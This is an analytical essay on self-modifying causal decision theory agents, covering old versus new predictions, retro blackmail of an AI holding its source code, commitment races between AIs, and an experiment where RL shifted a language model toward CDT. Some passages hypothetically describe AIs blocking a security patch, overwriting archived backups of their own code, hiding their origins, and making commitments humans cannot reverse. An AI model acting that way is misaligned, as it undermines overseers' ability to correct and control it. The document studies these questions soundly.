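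Arbital's other example, Omicron, hits followers of CDT with a sledgehammer whatever they choose. A causal reasoner that expected to meet Omicron would have a reason to stop using CDT even if its new rule prescribed all the same acts.

Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, ignores the agent's reasons. Arbital calls a problem "fair" to a decision theory if it is a reasonable test of that theory's advice. For functional decision theory, a problem is fair if the only thing about the agent's code that affects payoffs is how the agent is disposed to behave in any situation. Son-of-CDT resembles a logical decision theory mainly on fair problems. At 7:00, however, a CDT agent has no reason to disregard unfair problems, because a reward for alphabetical reasoning is an effect of the rewrite like any other.

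A less artificial example appears in the first comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Someone submits a program to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against programs that run timeless decision theory. If both players cooperate, each gets 5, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. The existing programs know the submission's code. Each is equally likely to face the submission or another program of its own kind, and has to choose without knowing which.

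A submission that runs CDT will defect. An existing program that cooperates therefore gets 5 against its own kind and 0 against the submission, an average of 2.5. If it defects, its own kind will defect too, and it gets 1. So the existing programs cooperate, and the CDT submission gets 6 when it plays one of them. A submission running timeless decision theory would have got 5, so the commenter concludes that followers of either theory should submit CDT. By the same reasoning, a causal reasoner about to play this game itself would install a rule that defects, even though the other players will read its code after the rewrite.

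Yudkowsky replied that timeless decision theory was designed for problems in which others respond directly to what the agent does, whereas in this game they respond to how the agent's decision depends on theirs. He also suggested that the existing programs might defect against every CDT submission to discourage such submissions. A CDT program would then get 1 and a timeless program would get 5, so a causal reasoner that expected this would install a cooperating rule. Yudkowsky considered it an open problem which side gets to set its terms first.

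"Son-of-CDT" therefore means whatever algorithm a causal reasoner would install given its beliefs at *t*, including its beliefs about how others will react to the choice, so the name can refer to more than one algorithm. Two causal reasoners with the same goals could install different rules if one expected Newcomb's predictor and the other expected the reversed predictor that Schwarz describes.

### Would the successor rewrite itself again?

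Suppose the successor gets another chance to edit its code at 10:00. It no longer uses CDT to decide, and its policy already covers this situation, because an offer to rewrite itself is one of its possible observations. Let ρ be any rule it could switch to. "Follow π until 10:00, then switch to ρ" is a complete plan that the agent could have installed at 7:00. It installed π because no available plan had a higher expected utility. The successor judges its options by the beliefs and causal effects that mattered at 7:00, and by that standard switching to ρ cannot be an improvement.

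The successor therefore does not return to two-boxing after a scan, whereas an agent that still used CDT to decide on later rewrites would. It also has no reason to move its dividing moment earlier by adopting a logical decision theory without exceptions, because it would then one-box on predictions from 6:00 scans and, judged from 7:00, lose $1,000 each time.

The same reasoning applies to any agents the successor builds. According to Arbital, they all share one dividing moment, the time when the original CDT agent first wrote code. Suppose the successor builds a helper at 10:00 to play Newcomb's problem for it. A predictor who scanned the successor at 8:00 might have foreseen what kind of helper it would build. If the helper treated 10:00 as its dividing moment, it would two-box against this predictor, who would have left the box empty. Judged from 7:00, the successor does better with a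 helper that also treats 7:00 as the dividing moment. The helper will give the same dividing moment to any agent it builds.

The successor's code can still change. If its policy is to install alphabetical reasoning whenever Upsilon appears, it will do so. It also keeps learning and acts on what it learns as its policy directs. But the standpoint from which it evaluates policies stays fixed. The argument assumes that at 7:00 the agent could consider every policy and assigned some probability to everything it would later encounter. A real agent might discover a possibility it had never thought of, or a mistake in its original calculations, and the formula does not determine what it should do then.

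This kind of stability is also easy to achieve. Arbital mentions Alphabetical Decision Theory, which always takes the first option in alphabetical order. It picks itself over Causal Decision Theory and Logical Decision Theory, so it is self-recommending too.

Because the dividing moment never moves, the timing of the first rewrite matters a great deal. If the agent rewrites itself at 9:00 instead of 7:00, the 8:00 scan comes before the rewrite, so the successor and all its descendants will two-box against any predictor who relies on that scan. A causal reasoner that expects such predictors should therefore rewrite itself as soon as it can.

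## Which predictions does the rewrite fail to cover?

However early the agent rewrites itself, someone may already know how it works. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an artificial agent that ends up in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers. Because they built it, they know how it reasons and can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. If they never look at its code after the rewrite, their prediction is based only on the original agent, and the successor defects just as the original would have. If they look at the new code and cooperate only when they expect the successor to cooperate, it cooperates.

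### Two scans of the same agent

Take again the agent that rewrites itself at 7:00 and two predictors, one who scans it at 8:00 and one who scanned it at 6:00 and foresaw the rewrite. Both are right 99% of the time, and the agent will know which of them it is facing. For each predictor, CDT at 7:00 compares two things the agent could install:

| CDT's estimate at 7:00 | Scan at 8:00 | Scan at 6:00 |
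|---|---|---|
| Chance of a full box if the agent installs one-boxing | 99% | 1% |
| Chance of a full box if the agent installs two-boxing | 1% | 1% |
| Value of installing one-boxing | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Value of installing two-boxing | $11,000 | $11,000 |

The 8:00 column shows the usual figures for a new prediction. In the 6:00 column, the agent puts the chance of a full box at 1% because it knows that it is a causal reasoner, that it will install two-boxing for old predictions, and that the predictor could tell. The figure stays at 1% when the agent considers installing one-boxing instead, because the scan would still contain the same code and the predictor would still have drawn the same conclusion from it.

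In a causal diagram, arrows run from the agent's original code to the rewrite and to the 6:00 scan result, and from the rewrite to the 8:00 scan result. To evaluate a rewrite, CDT cuts the arrow from the original code to the rewrite. The rewrite still affects the 8:00 result, but it was connected to the 6:00 result only through the original code, so the cut leaves those two unconnected. Choosing what to install when facing the 6:00 predictor is therefore another Newcomb's problem, with "install one-boxing" in place of taking one box, and CDT treats it the same way.

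Before deciding, an agent that evaluated the rewrite by EDT would regard installing one-boxing as evidence that the 6:00 scan had revealed a future one-boxer. It would therefore replace the 1% at the top of the table's right-hand column with 99% and install one-boxing for both predictors.

CDT recommends trying to get a fresh scan. If the 6:00 predictor offered to scan the agent again at 8:00 and use the new result, the agent would pay up to $979,000, because the rewrite would then affect the forecast. But the agent will not give up $1,000 to be a one-boxer when the predictor relies on the first scan.

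### Early and late clones

The clone case uses the payoffs from the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and its copy. The agent rewrites itself at 7:00. If the clone will be made at 8:00, installing cooperation is worth 2 and installing defection is worth 1. If the clone was made at 6:00, installing defection is worth 1 more than installing cooperation, however likely the clone is to cooperate. The 6:00 clone reaches the same conclusion when it rewrites itself, so the two defect against each other.

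Soares and Fallenstein agree with CDT that if we can change an agent's code after someone has copied it but before it plays, we should make it defect, because the change leaves the copy as it was. The 6:00 clone is different because it is going through the same deliberation as the agent, so any argument that persuaded one to install cooperation would persuade the other. Soares and Fallenstein hold that a player does better to cooperate when its opponent is guaranteed to act identically. CDT treats the two cases alike because the agent's rewrite has no causal effect on the other player's code in either one.

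This can divide a group of identical programs. Suppose the agent makes three copies of itself at 8:00, and the 6:00 clone, having rewritten itself, also makes three. All eight now run the same code. If the agent can tell which programs are its own copies, it cooperates with those three and defects against the other four.

### Agents that were never in contact

So far we could tell whether the rewrite covered a prediction by checking the time, because everything after 7:00 depended on the rewrite and nothing before it did. But something can happen after 7:00 without depending on the rewrite. Suppose engineers in a distant galaxy have independently written the same program as our agent, and no signal has ever passed between the two galaxies. Each agent has one unit of something it values and can give it up to produce two units of what the other values. The payoffs are the same as in the game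 between clones.

Our agent's rewrite doesn't affect the distant agent's choice, even if the distant agent chooses long afterward and reasons in exactly the same way. Installing a rule of keeping is therefore worth 1 more than installing a rule of giving, as with the 6:00 clone, so the successor and its counterpart both keep their units. An updateless agent would treat the two choices as linked, which Arbital describes as the ability to bargain acausally. Rewriting earlier would not help a causal reasoner here, because nothing it does at any time can affect the distant agent.

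A prediction made after the rewrite can also count as old when the predictor is in contact with the agent. Radio signals take about four hours to travel from Earth to Neptune. Suppose someone on Earth scans the agent at 6:00 and transmits the result to a predictor near Neptune, and the agent rewrites itself at 7:00. The scan arrives at about 10:00. A prediction made then is still an old one, even though it comes three hours after the rewrite, because news of the rewrite cannot arrive before about 11:00.

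A forecast can be new even if it draws almost entirely on early information. Suppose a predictor scans the agent at 6:00, makes a forecast, and then looks at the agent's code at 8:00 to check for anything unexpected. The agent knows about this second look. If installing two-boxing would lead the predictor to revise the forecast and empty the box, then installing one-boxing keeps the box full, and CDT recommends it. The predictor can work this out at 6:00 and forecast one-boxing, and at 8:00 it finds that the agent has installed one-boxing. The second look may never change a forecast, but it raises the agent's winnings from about $11,000 to about $990,000 because the predictor would change the forecast if the agent installed two-boxing.

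### Would a complete logical theory earn more?

Some participants in online discussions of son-of-CDT have doubted that a causal reasoner would stop at a partial repair. One of them imagined a CDT agent that wants to maximize the number of paperclips. It can keep control, hand over to a successor with the 7:00 exception, or hand over to one that follows a logical decision theory without exceptions. The successor without exceptions would also win the million from 6:00 predictors and use the extra money to make more paperclips. The participant argued that the CDT agent should therefore create this successor, since it is able to.

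The argument is right about which successors end up richer. If the two scan times are equally likely and both predictors are 99% accurate, the figures are:

| Successor | Average winnings of agents who install it | CDT's estimate at 7:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical theory without exceptions | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Logical theory with the 7:00 exception | $500,500 | $500,500 |

The first column compares different agents, whom the 6:00 predictor treated differently. In the second column, CDT takes the result of the 6:00 scan as given, which still puts the exception $500 ahead. The person who raised the paperclip example later acknowledged assuming that starting a successor would force the predictor to make a new prediction and put in the million.

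An older exchange concerned a predictor who examines the agent at 6:59 and knows what it will become a minute later. One participant pointed out that at 7:00 the agent is choosing between timeless decision theory and the same theory with a clause added for predictions made before the rewrite, not between boxes, and saw no reason to add the clause, even by CDT's standards. The reply was that the agent gains an extra $1,000 whenever the clause applies, because the rewrite has no effect on a predictor who has already examined the agent. An agent that gave weight to the thought "but the predictor knows I will change my code" would have been a one-boxer from the start.

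This reply correctly describes what CDT recommends. A causal reasoner holds the forecast fixed when it chooses between boxes, and CDT gives it no reason to do otherwise when it chooses between rules. It is harder to say whether holding the forecast fixed is a mistake. Arbital objects that CDT often gives the wrong expected payoff even for the act the agent goes on to perform. If two-thirds of people take one box, an agent that relies on this rate will expect about $667,667 from taking both, but will probably leave with $1,000. The agent at 7:00 can avoid this error by using what it knows about its own reasoning. It then expects $11,000 from the 6:00 predictor, which is what agents like it receive on average. The remaining disagreement is over the rule it did not install, which CDT values at $10,000 against the 6:00 predictor, although agents who install it average $990,000. The agent can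 accept both figures because it attributes the $990,000 to the full boxes those agents found, which it believes it could not have obtained by installing the rule itself.

The reply does depend on the exception being available. The older exchange ended near this point. One side assumed that the original algorithm would choose a general method and let that method determine the details, while the other assumed that the algorithm could specify how its successor handled each kind of case. Both sides agreed that they would need a language more precise than English to settle the question.

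If the agent can only keep CDT or install a logical theory without exceptions, then by CDT's calculation, installing the logical theory gains $979,000 on each new prediction and loses $1,000 on each old one. The agent installs it if the chance of a new prediction is above about 0.102%. A 6:00 predictor who knew that the agent had only these two choices would foresee this and fill the box, so the agent would end up richer because it had fewer options. The cost of the exception could have the same effect. With an even chance of each scan, an agent that had to spend $600 to write the exception would leave it out. Under the rewrite's idealized conditions, every rule is available and free, so the agent includes the exception.

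### When the agent cannot tell how old a prediction is

The successor can apply its exception only if it knows, or can reasonably guess, when the predictor got the information. Suppose it will have to choose without learning the date of the scan. Let *n* be the agent's probability at 7:00 that the prediction is new, and let *q*, as before, be the chance that the box is full if the prediction is old. If the predictor is infallible, the two policies are worth:

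One-box: *n* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *n*) × *q* × $1,000,000

Two-box: *n* × $1,000 + (1 − *n*) × (*q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000)

The terms containing *q* are the same in both lines, so they cancel. One-boxing is better by *n* × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is positive whenever *n* is above 0.001. With an even chance of each date, it is better by $499,000. A successor that is unsure of the date will therefore take one box unless it is more than 99.9% sure that the prediction is old.

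Fairly good evidence of an early scan may not be enough to justify two-boxing. If the predictor produces a certificate dated 6:00, and the agent thinks there is a 1 in 500 chance that the certificate is false and the scan took place after the rewrite, the successor should still one-box. This gains it an expected $1,000 by the standards of 7:00.

If a predictor reads the new code and predicts with accuracy *p*, one-boxing is better when *n* × (2*p* − 1) is greater than 0.001, where *n* is the chance of a new prediction. So *n* must be above about 0.102% if the predictor is right 99% of the time, and above 0.5% if it is right 60% of the time.

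The exception can even harm the agent by giving it a reason to find out when it was scanned. Suppose that at 7:00 it can buy a device that will reveal when an infallible predictor scanned it, and that old and new scans are equally likely. With the device, it can one-box on new predictions and collect an extra $1,000 on old ones, so CDT recommends paying up to $500 for it. But a predictor who scanned the agent at 6:00 will have foreseen the purchase and left the box empty. Agents who buy the device therefore average $500,500 minus its price, while agents without it always one-box and receive $1,000,000.

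Uncertainty is much less helpful in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If *n* is now the chance that the opponent is a clone made after the rewrite, and *c* is the chance that an earlier clone cooperates, the policies are worth:

Cooperate: *n* × 2 + (1 − *n*) × 2*c*

Defect: *n* × 1 + (1 − *n*) × (2*c* + 1)

Cooperating is better than defecting by 2*n* − 1, so the agent cooperates only if its opponent is more likely than not to be a late clone. In the group of eight programs described above, an agent that met one of the other seven at random and could not tell where it came from would have a three-in-seven chance of meeting one of its own copies, so it would defect. The threshold is higher than in Newcomb's problem because defecting against an early clone gains as much as cooperating with a late one.

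### The effect of a theory on the prediction

The mixed-date calculation is a special case of a result in Sjölander's model. If the clear box holds *x* and the opaque box may hold *z*, EDT does better than CDT when changing theories lowers the probability of a two-boxing forecast by more than *x*/*z*, which is 0.001 with the standard sums. In the mixed-date case, installing one-boxing lowers that probability by *n* × (2*p* − 1), so the two conditions agree. If the opaque box could hold only $2,000, the threshold would rise to one half, and a successor facing an infallible predictor would take one box only if the prediction were more likely to be new than old.

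Sjölander also considers rules that two-box with some probability and finds that one of these can be best. If a small increase in that probability always raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast by more than *x*/*z* times the increase, the best rule never two-boxes. If it always raises it by less, the best rule always two-boxes. Otherwise the best rule may lie in between. For example, a rule that two-boxes 49% of the time earns the million plus an average of $490 against a predictor who forecasts whichever act is likelier. Arbital notes that the original version of Newcomb's problem prevents this, because the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone expected to decide by flipping a coin.

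The model also distinguishes a statistical gap from a causal effect. The gap is how much more often the predictor forecasts two-boxing for people who take both boxes than for people who take one. EDT recommends one-boxing when this gap is larger than *x*/*z*. The causal effect is the effect of the decision theory on the forecast, and it must exceed the same ratio for a change from CDT to EDT to be worthwhile. For a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the gap is 0.98 whether the scan took place at 6:00 or at 8:00, but the causal effect is 0.98 for the 8:00 scan and zero for the 6:00 scan.

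Sjölander explains the difference by asking what would happen if someone changed the agent's decision theory from outside. A predictor who can observe effects of the new theory can adapt and remain accurate, while one who cannot may start making mistakes. The 6:00 predictor foresees the rewrite that the agent will in fact make, but would not foresee a different one imposed from outside at 7:00. CDT evaluates every possible rewrite as if it were imposed this way, so it treats the 6:00 predictor as right about the rule the agent is going to install and wrong about the alternatives.

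## What happens when someone else holds the agent's old source code?

The exception for old predictions costs the successor a prize in Newcomb's problem. It can also cost the successor money it already has, because someone with an old copy of its code can work out whether it would give in to a threat. Soares and Fallenstein describe two blackmail problems that differ in which version of the code the blackmailer has read.

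### Blackmail that a rewrite prevents

In the *Counterfactual Blackmail* problem, an AI has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher who is known to be honest, and who can perfectly predict an AI's behavior from its source code, gets hold of this AI's code. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost the AI and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the AI can stop it only by sending the researcher $100 million in that time. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only if quite sure that the AI will pay.

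Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can tell this from the code, so the researcher releases the virus and the AI pays. An AI that was certain to refuse would never be threatened, since releasing the virus would cost the researcher $150 million and bring in no payment. Even a risk-neutral researcher would need to be more than 60% sure of payment.

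Now suppose that the AI can rewrite itself at 7:00 and that the researcher copies its code at 8:00:

Install paying: −$100 million

Install refusing: $0

The rewrite determines what the researcher finds, so CDT recommends committing to refuse, and would have the AI spend up to $100 million for the chance to do so. CDT can recommend this even if the researcher is an imperfect predictor. Suppose the researcher always blackmails an AI that would pay, and has a probability *e* of mistakenly blackmailing one that would refuse. Refusing then costs an average of *e* × $150 million, which is less than the $100 million cost of paying as long as *e* is below two-thirds. If the researcher makes this mistake, the successor still refuses and loses $150 million, even though paying would then cost only $100 million.

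### Blackmail based on the original code

In the *Retro Blackmail* problem, the researcher has the AI's original code, say from 6:00. The AI can rewrite itself at 7:00, and at 9:00 the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher does not look at the new code, but knows that the AI had a chance to rewrite itself and uses the original code to work out what the rewrite would be.

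An AI that was going to install refusal at 7:00 would be safe, because the researcher would foresee this. CDT nevertheless advises against installing it. The researcher's decision depends on what the 6:00 code would do at 7:00, and the researcher finds this out by studying the copy. Nothing the AI does at 7:00 has a causal effect on the copy or on the conclusions drawn from it. If *b* is the probability that the researcher releases the virus, CDT therefore uses the same *b* for both policies:

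Install refusing: −*b* × $150 million

Install paying: −*b* × $100 million

Paying is better by *b* × $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein reason that if the copy would commit itself to refusing, no threat will come, and the AI's own choice makes no difference. If the copy would not commit itself, the threat will come anyway, and the AI is better off free to pay. The AI gains nothing in either case by modifying itself to refuse, so it keeps its policy of paying. The researcher foresees this, and the AI loses $100 million.

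Under a logical decision theory, the AI's choice also determines what the copy does. Rewriting itself to refuse therefore prevents the threat and any loss, while keeping the old policy loses $100 million. Such an agent doesn't need to rewrite itself, though. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of updateless decision theory that lists the possible outcomes from best to worst, here $0, −$100 million and −$150 million, and searches for a mathematical proof that one of the agent's policies leads to the best outcome. The agent can prove that refusing leads to $0, because the researcher's model of it would refuse too. However, no computer could complete the search, and the method can fail when outcomes depend on chance.

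A causal reasoner might even pay to remain vulnerable. Suppose that at 7:00 someone is about to install a security patch that would make the AI refuse blackmail, and the AI is certain the researcher will release the virus. By its own calculation, the patch would raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million, so it would pay any amount below $50 million to block the patch. If it pays $49 million, the figure Soares and Fallenstein give, and then pays the blackmailer $100 million, it has lost $149 million and believes it has saved $1 million. An AI whose original code would have accepted the patch loses nothing.

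### What the argument assumes

The $49 million figure requires *b* to be 1, and it is not obvious that it should be. To estimate *b*, the AI has to predict whether the copy would avoid the patch. If the AI expects the copy to do so, then *b* is 1, the AI avoids the patch too, and its expectation proves correct. Soares and Fallenstein say that *b* can consistently be 1, depending on how one draws the causal diagram.

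The opposite expectation can also confirm itself. If the AI expects the copy to accept the patch, then *b* is 0 and the patch costs nothing. A CDT agent is then indifferent, so it would be safe if it broke ties in favor of patches. But if there is even one chance in a thousand that the researcher will release the virus anyway, the patch costs an expected $50,000, and the AI declines it.

The argument also assumes that no causal path leads from the rewrite to the researcher's decision. Since two hours separate them, the AI might use that time to publish its new code. A researcher who read it and found a policy of refusing would hold back. Let *k* be the chance that the researcher checks the new code before deciding, and suppose that otherwise the virus is certain to be released:

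Install refusing: −(1 − *k*) × $150 million

Install paying: −$100 million

Refusing is better if *k* is more than one-third. If *k* is smaller, the answer again depends on what the AI expects of its copy. At a *k* of 10%, an AI that expects the copy to keep paying also keeps paying, because it expects refusing to cost $135 million and paying to cost $100 million. An AI that expects the copy to install refusal expects to lose nothing by doing the same, whereas a policy of paying would cost it $10 million on average, because the researcher might check and discover the policy. The small chance of a check thus removes the tie that made the safe outcome fragile. A blackmailer therefore benefits from making sure never to check the modified AI, since this restores the tie.

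The AI must also be sure that it is not the copy running on the researcher's computer, because if it were, its choice would affect the threat.

Soares and Fallenstein say that the AI would decline to protect itself even if it had the chance before the researcher obtained the original code. Whether this is right depends on where the researcher gets the code. If the researcher copies the running AI at 8:00, the copy contains whatever the AI installed at 7:00, and the case is the same as Counterfactual Blackmail. If the researcher instead steals a 6:00 backup from an archive at 8:00, installing refusal at 7:00 doesn't change the stolen code, and their claim holds. But an AI with access to the archive could install refusal at 7:00 and also replace the backup with its new code. CDT recommends this and would have the AI pay up to $100 million to do it, because it changes the code the researcher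 will steal.

An AI cannot protect itself by rewriting its code earlier if the blackmailer has the very first version, which existed before the AI could make any decision. But the programmers chose what went into that version, and their choice affected every later copy. If they follow CDT and want the AI to keep its money, they should build it to refuse all such blackmailers from the start, even though under CDT the finished AI should not make the same change itself.

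### Can designers leave the choice to the system?

Soares and Fallenstein use Retro Blackmail to answer an objection to studying decision theory at all. The objection is that an intelligent system would have reasons to find and correct faults in its own reasoning, so its programmers could leave decision theory to it. They reply that a self-improving system gets better at hitting its existing optimization target, which includes its way of evaluating options, and by default does not replace that target. A system that starts with CDT will correct whatever is a mistake by CDT's standards, and paying the retro blackmailer is not a mistake by those standards. They conclude that designers have to get the system's starting method of evaluating options right, as well as its preferences.

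Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* is named for features of this kind, which an AI's attempts to improve itself do not automatically correct. An AI that has trouble understanding general relativity will probably overcome this as its abilities grow, but an AI that wants paperclips will still want them however capable it becomes. If Soares and Fallenstein are right, decision theories are like goals in this respect.

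Soares and Fallenstein also consider a fallback in case nobody formalizes a satisfactory theory. Designers could have the system work out which decision theory people would have wanted if given more time, instead of using its own judgment. CDT would then no longer be choosing its own replacement. But people would have to trust the system with that task, and Soares and Fallenstein are not sure that present knowledge is enough even for this. Nobody knows which procedure reliably solves philosophical problems, and if people did know, they might be able to solve those problems themselves.

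Some defenders of CDT reply that the weakness matters only for a short time, because the original agent soon hands over to its successor and most of the predictors it meets after that will have studied the successor. The retro blackmail figures give this reply some support. Suppose the AI cannot tell whether a blackmailer has read its old code or its new code, and let *n* be the chance that it is the new code. The calculation is the same as for the chance of a check, with *n* in place of *k*, so the AI installs a policy of refusing everyone if *n* is above one-third. Blackmailers who have the old code can foresee this policy and will leave the AI alone. So if most predictors use the new code, the AI is protected against the rest as well.

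The protection disappears if a blackmailer can prove that the code is old, because the AI will then make an exception and pay. This gives blackmailers every reason to offer such proof. The successor goes on judging policies from the standpoint of 7:00, so someone who has the 6:00 code and knows what the AI believed at 7:00 can work out how it would answer a threat even many years later. The danger declines as old copies disappear or become harder to authenticate, but one surviving backup may be enough for blackmail. The practical risk therefore depends largely on how well the makers guard early versions.

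A different reply is that a system with the right goals would do well enough with CDT. If it were more powerful than any rival, it could stop anyone from building an AI that could threaten it. Designers also have no complete logical theory to install instead. As long as nobody is already predicting which program they will write, they need to consider only the causal effects of their choice. On this view, they can run a causal reasoner and let it build whatever successor has the best effects.

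Critics answer with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who is certain to reject anything less than $9.99 will get $9.99 from a causal reasoner, who would rather keep a cent than nothing. Suppose the responder adopted this policy after studying the causal reasoner's original code. Building a successor that offers less would not change the policy, so the causal reasoner sees no benefit in doing so, and its successor will also offer $9.99.

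Defenders doubt that a responder could identify the successors of causal reasoners. An agent's acts affect in countless ways which other agents come into existence, so "successor" has no clear boundary, and an AI could hide its origins. This is a good objection to a responder who punishes agents for their ancestry, but a responder with the original code can work out directly which offers the successor will make, without a theory of ancestry. The argument from overwhelming power avoids this problem only if no such responder exists yet or the AI can prevent one from appearing, and it doesn't address agents beyond the AI's reach. One critic accepts that CDT might be adequate for an early system with a limited task, if the system considers only a narrow range of events and cannot freely modify itself.

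This debate assumes that designers choose a decision theory, but the developers of language models may influence it by accident. In 2026, an experiment described in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gained 2 and a lone cooperator lost 1. For each problem, the experimenters generated 16 answers and scored each by how it would do on average against the others. If a share *c* of the other answers cooperate, the scores are:

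Cooperate: *c* × 1 − (1 − *c*) × 1 = 2*c* − 1

Defect: *c* × 2 + (1 − *c*) × 0 = 2*c*

Defecting always scores 1 point more, just as CDT calculates for a game against a copy. Training reinforced answers with above-average scores, so the model learned to defect. It also became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On a separate set of 130 questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way.

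The experimenters designed the training to produce this effect with few resources, and they have no good estimate of how large it would be in commercial training, where the pressure may be much weaker. For comparison, they asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which theory they preferred, and each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. In the discussion below the report, one commenter expects companies to make their AIs cooperate with one another, but argues that son-of-CDT is enough for this and that companies have no commercial reason to go further. Another thinks that training for cooperation would push models toward EDT or a logical theory, because these are the main alternatives the models already know. If the second commenter is right, a developer could avoid the partial repair without having considered retro blackmail.

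### Races to commit first

When several agents have a reason to rewrite themselves early, each may try to commit itself before the others do. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this as a race. A simple example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, that driver can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

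Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them both "bullies" and "cowards", since they make threats they expect to work and give in to credible threats from others. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely dictate what the others do. "First" here depends on whether an agent has already learned of the other side's commitment when it makes its own, not on clock time. The retro blackmailer's advantage from not looking also suggests this.

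An agent with a logical decision theory can still end up with less than its opponent. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a person and an updateless agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can predict the person perfectly. The person knows this and writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee it. The agent does foresee it and writes 1, because any higher number would earn it nothing. The agent gets less despite being the better predictor, because the person in effect committed first by not trying to predict the agent.

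If both sides commit before learning about each other, their commitments can lead to disaster. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they use different standards of fairness. One follows the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. If they have $100 million to divide and one AI has no use for more than $50 million, the Nash solution gives each $50 million. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives about $66.7 million to the AI that can use the whole sum and $33.3 million to the other. If each follows the standard that favors it, their claims add up to about $116.7 million. Each then regards the other as a bully, and they are committed to fighting.

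In the idealized rewrite, the agent has already considered every policy, so it loses nothing by committing early. A real agent has not worked out all the consequences of what it knows, so an early commitment may rest on a mistake that further thought would have corrected. But while it thinks, it may learn of another agent's commitment and have to give way. *The Commitment Races problem* compares this to a game in which the players would do better as a group by waiting, but each gains by moving sooner. Kokotajlo adds that AIs could make lasting commitments more easily than people can, by altering their code. But he does not predict disaster by default, and he is not certain that the problem is a big one.

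In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent AI could think for as long as it liked, provided it finished its own commitment before simulating the other side. The essay also argued that such an AI could limit the damage from a clash. In its example, two agents divide a pie, and each demands 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so the clash destroys only 6% of the pie. Larger demands destroy far more of the pie under the same rule. If each agent demands *d* percent, each ends up with 200 − 3*d* percent, down to a minimum of zero, so two demands of 60% leave each agent with 20%.

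Within days, the essay's author reported a possibly fatal flaw in the rule. An agent could add an exception for opponents who had committed themselves without knowing about it. Giving way to these opponents would avoid a damaging fight, and the exception could not have encouraged them to commit, because they had not known about it. But if agents generally add this exception, those who commit early and in ignorance win after all, and the race to commit first may return. The author still thought the rule might keep small clashes from becoming disasters.

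*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that the ability to make binding promises would help AIs trust each other but would also make their threats more credible. Some commitments may be believable only if no human can intervene, which gives the people who deploy AIs a reason to hand over decisions that they might later want to reverse.

Some researchers try to make clashes less harmful without deciding who should get what. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, however they would otherwise have bargained. For example, the two agents that each demand 60% could agree beforehand that if their demands clash, each will accept the 40% the other left over. Each then gets 40% instead of 20%. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies improvements that rest on commitments others can verify after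 the fact. However, agents may demand more if they expect to lose less from a clash. An agent may also be unable to accept such an arrangement if it bound itself to punish every excessive demand before it thought of the arrangement.

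## Can causal reasoning handle old predictions in some other way?

The successor two-boxes on old predictions because the causal reasoner that wrote it at 7:00 believed it could not affect a forecast from a 6:00 scan. Some authors agree that an agent should consider only what its choice causes, but argue that the agent can affect the forecast. They propose that the agent may itself be part of the prediction, that it decided before the scan, or that it is choosing a policy that was already in place when the predictor looked. Each proposal can lead to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but it would change the successor only if a causal reasoner at 7:00 had some reason to accept it.

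### An agent that may be the copy

Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by running a copy of the agent in a simulated room with two boxes. If the copy takes one box, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. The copy has the same thoughts as the original and sees the same things, so an agent deliberating in front of two boxes cannot tell whether it is the original or the copy.

Let *s* be its probability of being the copy. If it is the original, taking one box instead of two loses $1,000. If it is the copy, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the real box, which gains the original $1,000,000. Neither figure depends on what the other one does. For an agent that wants the original to have the money, CDT therefore gives:

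Advantage of one-boxing = *s* × $1,000,000 − (1 − *s*) × $1,000

One-boxing comes out ahead when *s* is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. With one original and one copy, the natural value for *s* is one half, which puts one-boxing $499,500 ahead. The statistician Radford Neal does this calculation in *When to take one box, when to take two*. He points out that if the original and the copy both take one box instead of two, the original gains twice as much, $999,000, because each of them is making the choice.

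The argument does not involve backward causation, because the original's choice affects nothing that came before it. In the discussion of *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum essay that makes the same case, the essay's author lists the events in order. The predictor scans the original, runs the copy, makes its forecast from the copy's choice, and only then lets the original choose.

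The essay also applies the argument to counterfactual mugging. Suppose the predictor runs a copy of the agent only if the coin lands tails, and shows the copy a coin that landed heads. An agent that sees heads is then equally likely to be the original or the copy, so paying is worth $4,950 to it. A policy of paying is worth the same amount to a causal reasoner that has not yet seen the coin.

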